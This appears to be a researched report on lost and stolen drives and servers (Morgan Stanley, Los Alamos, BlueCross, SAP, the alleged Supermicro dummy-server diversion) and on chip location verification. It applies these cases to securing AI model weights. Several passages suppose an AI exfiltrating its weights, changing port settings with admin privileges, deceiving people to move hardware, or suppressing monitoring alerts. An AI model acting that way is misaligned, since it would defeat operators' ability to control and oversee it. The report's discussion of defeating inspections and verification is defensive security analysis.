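Morgan Stanley could have made the loss of the data center drives nearly harmless by encrypting them from the start and destroying the keys before the moving company arrived. The consultant in Oklahoma who bought some of the used drives would then have found nothing readable on them.

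The bank could have protected its customers with a step taken entirely inside its own building, even though the moving company dropped its subcontractor, the reseller misunderstood the condition of the drives and nobody opened the certificates. It would still have lost track of its property and paid for services it did not receive.

Destroying the keys would not have been enough for the branch servers, which might still have held older data that was never encrypted. Chandramouli and Hibbard say self-encrypting drives can reduce this risk because the user cannot turn the encryption off. Some small areas of these drives may still be unencrypted, such as those a computer reads before it starts up.

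The owner also needs evidence of encryption that remains available after the device is lost. In *Morgan Stanley fined millions for selling off devices full of customer PII*, Ducklin notes that many data protection regulators treat a drive as wiped if nobody can decrypt it. But the owner must be able to show that it activated the encryption correctly and that whoever gets the drive cannot obtain the key. Morgan Stanley could not have shown this for its branch servers because it had not monitored their encryption. An owner that encrypts its drives therefore still needs good records, which must cover keys and settings as well as serial numbers.

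Losing a drive can have legal consequences even if the drive is well encrypted. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that in some jurisdictions, losing control of sensitive information counts as a data breach, whether or not anyone reads it. The owner might still have to notify people about a lost drive that no one can read.

An AI company could protect retired drives that hold model weights in the same way. The protection is much weaker while the model is in use, because the servers need the key to load the weights. A person or program with permission to read the files would normally receive them already decrypted, and could copy them to an unencrypted drive. That copy would stay readable even if the company later destroyed the original key.

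## Drives missing from secured sites: Los Alamos, BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee and SAP

Morgan Stanley allowed its drives to leave, but at three other organizations, storage media disappeared, or seemed to, from secured rooms while the equipment was still in use. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, had several such incidents between 2000 and 2006, including the three in the table below. Someone stole 57 drives from the health insurer BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee in 2009, and the German software company SAP lost four disks in 2022.

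| Incident | First signal | Delay | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 2000: two hard drives | Staff fetching equipment during a wildfire | 24 days before the director heard | Late: the drives may have been gone for months |
| Los Alamos, July 2004: two disks | An inventory check | Nearly 7 months to establish that the disks had never existed | Wrong |
| Los Alamos, 2006: files on a flash drive | Police searching a home | At least 6 weeks, perhaps more than a year | Irrelevant: nobody had listed the drive |
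| BlueCross, 2009: 57 hard drives | A server that stopped responding | 3 days | Irrelevant: the server alert came first |
| SAP, 2022: four solid-state disks | Unclear, but one disk turned up on eBay | Up to 7 months | Too late to stop the disks leaving |

Of these five incidents, only the one in July 2004 clearly began with a count, and in that case nothing was missing.

### Two drives behind a photocopier

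The Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST) is a US government team that responds to nuclear terrorism. In 2000 its members at Los Alamos kept laptop drives in a vault so they could take them on missions to disarm a nuclear device. Two of the drives, each about the size of a deck of cards, went missing. Baker and Hamilton (2000) reviewed the case for the president and the energy secretary in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, and warned that the data on the drives could help a hostile country or group develop a nuclear weapon.

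On May 7, with a wildfire approaching, team members went to secure the equipment and found the drives missing. Energy Department rules required them to report this within eight hours, but the lab's director did not hear of it until June 1. On June 16 both drives turned up behind a photocopier, outside the vault but inside the weapons design division's secure area.

The last full inventory was in January, according to Route Fifty's *Top officials promise to solve mystery of disappearing, reappearing drives* (2000), so Baker and Hamilton thought the drives could have been missing for five months. The Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier* reported that someone saw them during an inventory on April 7, which would reduce the maximum time missing to ten weeks.

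Between counts, the lab had no record of who had the drives. At a U.S. House hearing, Representative Fred Upton said that 26 people had unrestricted access to the vault and could take the drives without leaving a written record. Another congressman, Bart Stupak, said the city library in Menominee, Michigan, had a more sophisticated tracking system (Route Fifty, *Los Alamos stumbles again on security*, 2000).

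The lack of records also made it easier to excuse the delay. Some lab employees told Baker and Hamilton that the drives were not truly missing until May 30, when staff established that nobody had taken them to another laboratory for an exercise. A sign-out sheet could have shown that in minutes. Lab managers rejected the employees' argument and said the eight hours allowed for reporting the loss had started on May 7.

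Fear may also have contributed. Baker and Hamilton found that NEST members were frightened or intimidated by the response to earlier security lapses. They recommended ending the department's "zero tolerance" policy on information security so that employees could report incidents without fearing undue reprisals.

Recovering the drives did not show whether the secrets were safe. The lab's director, John Browne, acknowledged that a team member could have taken the drives and copied them elsewhere. Baker and Hamilton could not determine what had happened to the drives, or whether they had been behind the photocopier the whole time. A count on June 17 would have found both drives present but would not have shown whether anyone had copied them. The owner of a drive holding model weights would face the same uncertainty if the drive went missing for a few weeks and was then found.

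Baker and Hamilton recommended bar codes, a sign-out procedure and encryption. Bar codes and sign-outs would have shown sooner that the drives were gone and who had them. Encryption would have protected the data while the drives were missing, but not from a team member who could unlock them.

### Accountable media

Los Alamos used the term "classified removable electronic media" (CREM) for computer disks, removable hard drives and CDs that held classified information. The more sensitive items were "accountable", meaning staff had to list each one in an inventory and be able to produce it at a check. *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines accountable CREM as media holding secret restricted data, top secret information or specially sensitive information. "Restricted data" is a legal category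 for information about nuclear weapons and nuclear materials.

The lab must have started with roughly 35,000 pieces of CREM, because by March 2005 it had destroyed about 15,000 and moved the other 20,000 into 20 central vaults run by a small number of security specialists. If staff had recorded one item in 10,000 wrongly, a full count would have produced three or four apparent losses.

In December 2003, Los Alamos could not find ten classified disks, and the University of California, which ran the lab for the government, halted some computer operations. Officials said the disks might have been destroyed as planned without anyone recording it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*. In May 2004, an inventory check left another item unaccounted for, which the lab's press release called "a single accounting discrepancy", according to *Not Again!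 Los Alamos Loses Secret Disk* (2004).

That explanation was often plausible. GAO describes a separate case from March 2004 in which investigators concluded that someone had destroyed a disk without the proper paperwork. But it is also a convenient way to explain a real loss. *Another Computer Hard Drive is Missing at Los Alamos*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes a hard drive that staff could not find during an annual audit. The lab at one point told the Energy Department that the drive had been destroyed, but POGO says there was no evidence of this.

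### The disks that never existed

On July 7, 2004, Los Alamos reported two more classified disks missing. A week later a laser accident partially blinded a student. On July 16 the lab's director suspended all work except activities designated critical. On July 23 the Energy Department ordered its other sites to stop working with accountable classified removable electronic media (CREM) until they had counted all of it.

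Officials from the lab, the university, the department and the FBI searched for the disks for months. They grew so frustrated that at one point they speculated the disks had never existed, according to *Los Alamos Workers Axed* (2004). By mid-August, news reports citing an FBI investigation said that the disks had never existed and blamed a mix-up over bar codes (*Los Alamos halts work in wake of apparent security breach*, Physics Today, 2004). The lab would not confirm the reports. In September it forced out five employees over the missing disks and unsafe lab practices.

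The Energy Department announced on January 28, 2005, that staff had recorded bar codes for two disks that nobody ever made, a finding the FBI's investigation supported, according to CBS News' *'Missing' Nuke Disks Never Existed*. GAO adds that the employees responsible later falsified inventory records to cover up the mistake.

The count correctly showed that two disks listed in the inventory were not in the vault. But the lab compared only the list and the shelves, so it could not tell whether someone had taken the disks or they had never been there. Separate evidence that each disk had been created, such as a log kept by the computer that wrote it, would probably have shortened the search. The falsified records also made the search harder, because investigators could no longer assume that the inventory honestly recorded what staff had believed.

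### What the shutdown cost

The lab estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the lab, put the upper limit at $370 million. GAO found neither figure accurate, because the lab had never recorded how much time its staff spent on the shutdown. The lab's estimate left out most support costs, while NNSA treated whole units as idle until every activity in them had resumed.

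The false alarm accounts for only part of this cost. GAO lists 11 safety incidents in the 15 months before the shutdown, including two in which workers were nearly killed, and the director cited both safety and security when he stopped work. Spending at the department's other sites is a better measure of what the false alarm cost, because those sites stopped only their work with accountable CREM. They reported spending $13.2 million, although most of the figures were estimates. Some of the money paid for useful work, such as destroying unused disks and training staff.

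At Los Alamos, the last activities resumed in May 2005, about ten months after the shutdown began. The disruption prevented Sandia National Laboratories from making 300 neutron generators, weapon components that cost $75,000 each. Almost all the affected programs had recovered by the end of September 2005. NNSA cut the University of California's fee for 2004 by $5.8 million over the security lapses, even though no disk was missing, according to AFP's *US admits 'missing' disks behind Los Alamos purge never existed* (2005).

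The false alarm also weakened later oversight. Independent inspectors normally examined the lab's classified computer systems every two years. Gregory H. Friedman, the Energy Department's inspector general, told Congress that by October 2006 they had not done so for about four years, partly because of the 2004 shutdown (Friedman, 2007, *Statement of Gregory H. Friedman*). The change of contractor at the lab and the inspectors' other work also contributed to the delay. The inspectors were just beginning their overdue inspection when police discovered a real loss.

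The evidence that false alarms made staff complacent is weaker. The lab's dismissive press release in May 2004 is consistent with complacency, but two months later managers closed the lab over a similar discrepancy. The falsified records suggest a different danger, which Baker and Hamilton anticipated in 2000. Employees who expect a clerical error to end careers have a reason to hide it, and a mistake that could have been corrected quickly can become a national security investigation.

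An organization with enough unresolved inventory discrepancies cannot investigate each one as Los Alamos did. *UK Spy Agency Cannot Account for Thousands of Devices* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, has lost track of thousands of devices and that some may hold secrets. One more missing drive would be easy to overlook among that many unexplained entries.

### A drive that no inventory listed

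On October 17, 2006, police in Los Alamos County answered a call at the home of a former employee of a lab subcontractor. They searched it and seized more than 200 classified documents on paper and a flash drive holding images of classified documents. But eWeek's *Los Alamos Security Contractor Fumbles Nuclear Weapons Data* and a letter from POGO describe three drives, and POGO counted 408 classified documents on them.

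Friedman's office interviewed more than 80 people and published its findings in *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*. The worker had been scanning classified documents in a vault-type room, one of 139 at the lab, for an electronic archive project that ran from September 2005 to August 2006. If the worker took the files before the project ended, police found them at least six weeks later and perhaps more than a year later.

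The worker carried out a copy of the files on a drive that nobody had registered, so no count of accountable media would have revealed the copy. Every disk in the room's library of listed CREM could still have been in place. Nobody had disabled the ports on the room's classified computers, so, as Friedman noted, the worker could create new CREM by copying files to a small drive.

The inventory may have led the lab to weaken its protection. After an earlier security incident, the lab had bought locks for the racks that held its classified computers. Managers later decided that a rack in a vault-type room did not need locking if it contained no CREM. The computers in this room held no CREM, so staff left their racks unlocked, even though the computers had access to classified data. Lab officials acknowledged that locking the racks would have blocked access to the ports and could have prevented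 the copying.

The room's security plan omitted several scanners, a printer and some unclassified computers, so security officials had never assessed the risks they posed. One of these computers had open ports and an internet connection, so someone could also have sent classified files out over a network. The worker also had access to the printer, although the job did not involve printing.

The federal office overseeing the lab had the equivalent of one and a half employees to catch these problems, and they reviewed security plans without visiting to check them. At the lab, the same person often ran a computer system and acted as its security officer. With about 80% of the lab's organizations reporting, Friedman found that 62% of the security officers identified could be supervising their own work.

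Friedman told Congress that one of the most disturbing aspects of the case was that local police, not the lab, had discovered it. He said the loss might never have come to light without that chance discovery. He suggested unannounced security checks and more monitoring of activity on classified computers, using specialized software and logs. Such monitoring might detect the copying itself, whatever device someone uses.

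### Fewer disks and closed ports

A site can reduce the number of drives it has to count by using diskless workstations, which load their software and data from a central server and have no drives of their own to remove. By the spring of 2006, Los Alamos had a "diskless computer discussion group" that included people responsible for configuring its computers.

The group recognized that removing the disks was not enough, since a diskless computer with a working port can still copy files to a drive that someone brings in. In emails that March and April, its members worried that the lab had no common way to control ports where classified and unclassified equipment shared a room. One wrote that it would be "a simple matter" to plug in a recording device and write to it. The lab had discussed the weakness about six months before police found the flash drive, but had not adopted a site-wide solution.

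After a scientist removed classified files in 1999, the energy secretary had already ordered the weapons laboratories to make it physically impossible to move classified information onto unclassified systems. Los Alamos disabled some devices but left many ports open, and the Energy Department never added the requirement to its computer security policy.

After the 2006 discovery, the lab reported that it had secured virtually all its vulnerable USB ports and ordered staff to collect and control all flash drives. It also told them to lock every classified computer rack. Friedman's office did not have time to verify that this work was complete.

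Before 2006, some offices had covered their ports with tamper-evident tape, and others had disabled them in software. Tape helps only if someone inspects it. A software setting can prevent copying, but an administrator, or an AI system with the same privileges, may be able to change it. A physical block is therefore better for an operator worried about its own AI, because only a person with access to the machine can remove it.

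Closing the ports would not have stopped the worker from printing documents. Printing model weights would be impractical, since one terabyte at 3,000 bytes per page would fill more than 300 million pages. With the ports closed and the racks locked, the main remaining way to steal weights would be over the network.

### A server that stopped responding

BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee lost its drives while moving out of leased offices at Eastgate Town Center in Chattanooga. Its last staff there left on June 26, 2009. The company gave most of the space back to the landlord but kept a network closet containing servers that it planned to move in November. The closet had a biometric and keycard lock, and a second door with a keyed lock. The landlord provided the building's security from the end of June.

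According to HHS's *Resolution Agreement* (2012), the insurer's settlement with the US Department of Health and Human Services, the company received an alert on Friday, October 2, that a server at Eastgate was not responding. Nobody investigated until Monday, October 5, when employees discovered that someone had stolen 57 hard drives. The company explained that the alert had not indicated a theft and that the unresponsive server did not seem to be affecting operations.

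The response was understandable, because the server helped store recordings of customer service calls, and few people would have noticed that it was down. But nobody is in an empty office to notice a forced door, so a failure there should get a faster visit than one in a staffed building. A guard who checked on Friday might not have caught the thief, but would have discovered the theft up to three days sooner.

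BlueCross did not detect the loss through its inventory, although a good inventory would have helped it work out what was on the drives. Its investigation found health information about 1,023,209 people, including diagnosis codes and Social Security numbers. The data consisted of more than one million audio recordings and over 300,000 videos, so anyone looking for personal details would have had to go through the recordings one by one.

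The settlement describes the data as "encoded", but HHS calls the drives unencrypted in its public summary. An unusual file format may slow a thief down, but it does not protect data the way encryption does. According to HealthLeaders, the company said it had no indication that anyone had misused the data.

BlueCross reported the breach to HHS on November 3, 2009, and agreed in March 2012 to settle for $1.5 million without admitting liability. Hunton's *HHS Settles First Breach Notification Rule Case for $1.5 Million* notes that this was the first settlement under the federal rule requiring health organizations to report such breaches.

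The company also agreed to a 450-day corrective plan. It had to improve its policies on building access and media storage, train its staff and carry out two reviews, including unannounced site visits. The reviewers had to check random samples of 25 storage media and 25 portable devices. These checks could find badly protected drives, but the required policies did not include a deadline for investigating an unresponsive server. The insurer had a signal within about a day of the theft but did not send anyone to look at the time.

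### A disk for sale on eBay

SAP's case is less well documented, because most of the public account comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the technology news site The Register. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Lost SSD from SAP data center found on eBay*, which relayed that account, four solid-state disks disappeared from SAP's data center in Walldorf, Germany, in November 2022. An SAP employee later bought a disk on eBay and confirmed that it was one of the four. It held personal records of more than 100 SAP employees.

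An internal investigation reportedly found that someone had moved the disks from the data center to an unsecured building on the same site, where they were stolen. The data center was supposed to be secure, but nobody physically checked people as they left.

It is not clear how SAP first noticed the loss. The reports imply that the company already considered the disks missing when the employee bought one, but they do not say whether a count had revealed the loss. Malwarebytes' *Company finds lost SSD—and confidential data—for sale on eBay* (2023) calls it highly unlikely that an employee bought one of the missing disks by chance. If SAP was searching for its own disks online, its records may have helped it recognize this one. But the records had not kept the disk on the site, and the other three were still missing when the story became public in late June 2023.

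SAP declined to comment on internal investigations but said it had no evidence that anyone had taken confidential customer data or personally identifiable information through these disks "or otherwise". This is hard to reconcile with the report that the recovered disk held employees' personal records, unless SAP meant only customers' information. The disappearance was reportedly the fifth time in two years that disks had gone missing from SAP's European data centers.

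## The Supermicro case: dummy servers shown to inspectors

US prosecutors allege that people connected with the server maker Supermicro sent servers to China and filled a warehouse with replicas for inspectors to count. The replicas would have hidden the missing servers, whereas the thief who took 57 drives from BlueCross left 57 empty slots.

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and of servers containing them, to China. On March 19, 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro, sat on its board and was a senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker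 and "fixer".

Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Supermicro is not a defendant. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which summarizes the indictment, says that every fact it describes is only an allegation.

### The alleged route to China

According to the Justice Department, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. The servers then went to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

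If this is right, Supermicro's delivery records could have been accurate up to the delivery to Company-1. The claim that the servers would stay there was false. Morgan Stanley had a similar problem, since its drives also left with permission and went astray after the last handover it could see.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, puts that period at three weeks. That is at least $170 million a week, about seven times Company-1's average weekly purchases over the two years.

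The number of servers is less clear. An FBI official refers to "hundreds of servers" in the Justice Department's statement, but to "significant quantities" in the Manhattan prosecutors' version, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Both statements put the number of dummy servers in the thousands, so "hundreds" is probably too low.

### The state of the case in December 2026

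No jury has heard the evidence yet. On October 8, 2026, Sun changed his plea from not guilty to guilty on four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

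The plea establishes Sun's guilt on those counts, but it does not establish Liaw's guilt or every detail of the indictment. Both news reports still attribute the dummy servers to the indictment, not to anything Sun admitted in court.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). His trial was due to start in November 2026 but has moved to March 2027. His lawyer had told the court in June that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, and argued that the subpoenaed documents could help Liaw's defense. Chang has not appeared in court.

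Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, has called the company a victim of the scheme. An investigation that its board finished in August found no evidence that current senior managers knew about the scheme (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). But the company dismissed or disciplined several employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies.

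Government inquiries continue, and *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026) lists subpoenas and inquiries from the grand jury, the SEC, the Commerce Department and foreign authorities. Taiwanese prosecutors have also charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China (ABC News, *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China*, 2026). It is unclear whether the two cases involve the same servers.

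### Two inspections

As Company-1 bought more, Supermicro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which follows the indictment closely. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang then worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly managed the auditors' access together with Company-1's executives and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. He also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data center space for its purchases.

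Supermicro carried out one of these audits in August 2025. Prosecutors say that the real servers had already gone to China by then, and that the auditors saw non-working replicas in a warehouse Company-1 rented.

The US Commerce Department carried out the second inspection in December 2025. It was a post-shipment verification, a check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly put labels and serial number stickers on the replicas and their boxes. Sun also allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

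Both sets of inspectors apparently relied on the buyer's paperwork, access to a building the buyer controlled, and labels. If someone moves a label from a real server to a replica, the label still matches the inventory, but neither describes the machine in the box.

The replicas may not have fooled the Commerce Department's inspectors. Some news reports say they did, but the Department of Justice describes only "an attempt to pass" the inspection. Prosecutors filed the indictment about three months later. Supermicro's own checks seem to have been less effective. *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) quotes David Rybicki, a lawyer who specializes in corporate investigations, as saying the allegations described a "Potemkin warehouse" that the compliance staff had apparently failed to detect.

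Surveillance cameras recorded the replicas being prepared, and prosecutors have released stills from the footage. They have not said who ran the cameras or when investigators obtained the recordings. The footage is useful evidence for a trial, but the servers had allegedly been gone for months when it was recorded.

### The arithmetic of a sample

Inspectors rarely look at every server, and they don't need to when equipment is simply missing. Suppose a buyer should have 1,000 servers but 50 are gone, and an inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those servers. Each one has a 95% chance of being there, so the chance that all 60 are there is about 0.95^60, or 4.6%. (The exact figure is slightly lower because the inspector never picks the same server twice.) The inspector therefore has a little over a 95% chance of finding at least one missing server.

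Now suppose the buyer has put a labeled dummy in each of the 50 gaps. The inspector finds all 60 serial numbers and concludes that no servers are missing. A bigger sample would not help, because even scanning all 1,000 labels would reveal nothing wrong.

| What the inspector does | State of the 50 missing servers' places | Chance of finding at least one problem |
|---|---|---|
| Checks 60 random labels | All empty | Just over 95% |
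| Checks 60 random labels | 10 empty, 40 with labeled dummies | About 46% |
| Checks 60 random labels | All with labeled dummies | 0% |
| Tests 60 random machines | All with labeled dummies | Just over 95% |
| Tests 60 machines chosen by the buyer | All with labeled dummies | 0% if the buyer picks only real ones |

The fourth row assumes a test that no dummy can pass. With such a test, inspecting the sample is just as likely to detect dummies as it was to detect gaps.

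Random testing would have been even more effective against the scheme prosecutors describe, in which dummies made up far more than 5% of the stock. If half the servers in a warehouse are dummies, testing five at random will expose at least one about 97% of the time, and if all of them are dummies, the first test will expose one.

Small substitutions are much harder to find. With 10 dummies among 1,000 servers, an inspector would need to test about 260 machines for a 95% chance of finding at least one. With a single dummy, the inspector would need to test 950.

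### Testing the machine instead of the label

The simplest test for a dummy server is to switch it on. The replicas in the indictment did not work, so they would have failed. Switching on a server takes more effort than scanning a sticker, because an AI server with eight Nvidia chips can draw around 10 kilowatts and a warehouse may not have the power or cooling for it. Inspectors could take a few randomly chosen servers to a site that has both.

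A server that starts could still be a cheaper model in an expensive model's case, so the inspector also needs to know which chips are inside. Attestation can show this. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes or keeps a certificate for the matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against the certificate. The number is new each time, so replaying an earlier answer doesn't work. The indictment names Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, all of which support attestation.

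A sticker is easy to move to another object, while a key inside a chip is very hard to extract. But a valid signature proves only that a genuine chip produced it. To confirm that the chip is in the server being inspected, the inspector should connect to the server directly, using their own equipment and with no other network attached. Location verification is meant to solve the separate problem of checking a chip's location from a distance.

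Electricity use is a cruder check. A thousand such servers running at full load would need about 10 megawatts before cooling, and a utility company can confirm whether a site uses that much. Servers still in their boxes use no electricity, but an inspector could reasonably ask why a company that bought $2.5 billion of computers, supposedly for its own operations, had not plugged them in. The alleged false leases suggest that someone expected this question.

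A lack of repair requests could also suggest that servers have been diverted. In any large group of servers, some fail every week, and the owner normally asks the manufacturer for parts or help. An Nvidia spokesperson told Gerut that the company provides no service or support for diverted systems. A large customer that never asks for support may have a good explanation, such as its own repair staff, but the manufacturer still has a reason to visit.

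### Who chooses the sample and who does the counting

A good test can still fail if the buyer decides which machines the inspector sees. In the example of 1,000 servers, 950 are real, and the buyer can easily pick 60 of those to show the inspector. The inspector should draw the sample from the manufacturer's shipping records, not from a list the buyer supplies, and announce the choice only on arrival. Short notice also helps, because setting up thousands of dummies takes time. Prosecutors say the preparation for the Commerce Department's visit took place in advance.

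Supermicro also had a financial interest in letting the orders through. The Wire China (2026) calculated that about 5% of what Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025 came from the front company. Prosecutors say Company-1 had become one of Supermicro's 15 largest customers. A compliance officer who blocked these orders would have turned away a lot of revenue, and one of the people allegedly trying to release them was a founder and board member.

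An earlier investigation at Supermicro shows how little a review of documents can reveal. The accounting firm EY resigned as the company's auditor in October 2024, saying it could no longer rely on what management told it. A board member, helped by an outside law firm and forensic accountants, then examined 11 export transactions that EY had noted. She found no evidence that anyone had tried to get around export controls or knew that products might be diverted, although the alleged scheme was already under way. It isn't public whether any of the 11 transactions involved Company-1. If any did, the paperwork would have named Company-1 as the end user, and a reviewer who did not visit the servers would have had little reason to doubt it.

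The board's 2026 investigation examined the transactions in the indictment and a selection of other customers who had bought restricted products. The two independent directors who led it did not report to Liang or the sales staff, which is better than having the sales side choose a "friendly" auditor. But the company still paid for the work, as cloud operators pay the firms that audit them, and it has published few details of the findings.

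The Commerce Department gained nothing from the sales, so its inspectors were the most independent of those who looked at the servers. Relabeled dummies would still have fooled them if they had only read the labels. An inspection needs an independent inspector, a sample that the inspector chooses, and a test of the machine itself.

### What would be different if an AI arranged the move

Prosecutors describe people who wanted to make money from Chinese buyers, and nothing in the indictment suggests that an AI system arranged the scheme. The case is still relevant to the third route by which an AI could relocate, the physical movement of hardware, because it shows that inventory records and labels can match even when the servers are in another country. An operator investigating a suspicious shipment of its own servers should therefore test some of the machines that supposedly stayed behind,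 using equipment that the suspected AI cannot control.

The labor is much harder to transfer. *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the defendants allegedly organized a team in Southeast Asia to set up the dummies, and arranged its meals and van transport. They also needed executives at Company-1, brokers, a logistics company and someone to make thousands of replicas. Each of these people could have made a mistake, appeared on camera or told the authorities. Prosecutors now cite the group's messages about quantities and delivery addresses.

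An AI would have to pay or deceive a similar group of people. Deception might be enough for some of the work, since a driver who collects a pallet with a valid shipping order has no reason to ask who wrote it. An innocent explanation for putting serial numbers on thousands of servers that don't work is harder to think of, and a larger substitution requires more people to accept it.

Dummies are also less useful in a working data center than in a warehouse. Nobody expects a boxed server to respond over the network, but a server in a rack normally does, and a replica would not. The missing response could trigger an alert within hours, although BlueCross took three days to act on one. An AI that controls the monitoring software might be able to suppress the alert, which is a reason to have a person test the machine at the rack.

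Even that test would reveal nothing if the AI had only sent a copy of its weights over the network, because every server in the building would be genuine and pass attestation.

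## Chips that report where they are

Location verification is a proposal to check where chips are without visiting them. An inspector has to travel to a data center to test its servers, and an owner who knows the date can prepare. With location verification, a trusted server sends a chip a message over the network, times the reply and calculates the farthest away the chip could be. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other device holds, so the dummy servers in the Supermicro indictment could not have sent a valid reply.

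Interest in the idea comes mainly from US export controls. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces them, has too few resources to follow chips through many countries and companies. A company could also use the same measurement to track its own equipment. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to track its in-house AI chips across its data centers and protect them against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

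### How a delay becomes a distance

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a challenge-response protocol between a chip and a "landmark", a server in a known place. The landmark sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, but also records the round-trip time.

No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be:

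maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go to the chip and back, so a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds is at most 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. Light in optical fiber travels only about 200 km in a millisecond, which would reduce the limit to 1,000 km. A cautious verifier would still use the 1,500 km limit, because radio links can carry signals through the air at almost the full speed of light.

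| Round-trip time | Maximum distance at light speed | Maximum distance through fiber |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km | 4,000 km |

Real replies take longer than the formula's minimum because cables follow indirect routes, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the chip's maximum possible distance, so a slow reply from the next building may not rule out that the chip is in another country.

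However, adding delay cannot make a distant chip look near. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 17 milliseconds to answer a challenge from a landmark in Singapore, regardless of the owner's equipment. A relay in Singapore would not help, because it would have to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that smugglers could use private cables and other fast connections to make a chip seem to be somewhere else. This could work if the verifier estimates distance from typical internet speeds. If the verifier assumes that traffic covers 100 km in a millisecond, it will place a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds within 500 km, although a direct fiber cable would let the chip answer that fast from 1,000 km away. Using the light-speed limit avoids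 this error but leaves a larger area where the chip could be.

Several landmarks can locate a chip more precisely than one. Each measurement places the chip within a circle around a landmark, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen. Ruling out China is harder for a chip in Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, because a landmark there would need a reply in under a millisecond.

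### Keys, landmarks and silent chips

The method fails if someone can extract a chip's key and load it into a small device next to the landmark. The device would answer on time while the chip worked in another country. Avellar and Grunewald point out that anyone who controls a landmark can also falsify its measurements directly. They recommend dense networks of landmarks near the countries where diversion is most likely.

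A chip also has to be switched on and connected to answer a challenge, so the method reveals little about servers in transit or in a warehouse. The verifier can't distinguish servers waiting for installation from servers on their way to China, because neither respond. The verifier therefore needs a list of the chips that should be responding, and has to treat a long gap in responses as a reason to investigate.

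Many chips would stop reporting for ordinary reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Staff there physically replaced about 0.45% of them per year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would permanently lose about 450 chips a year to faults, more than one a day. Others would stop reporting temporarily during maintenance.

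Regular contact may also be awkward for an AI developer. A location check sends only tiny messages, but it needs an outside connection, and the data centers that protect model weights most carefully may allow very few of these.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own monitoring software in December 2025 as an optional service to help data center operators keep their GPUs running. The customer installs a program on its servers, and it sends GPU data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, keeps an inventory, reports faults and uses attestation to check the GPUs' integrity.

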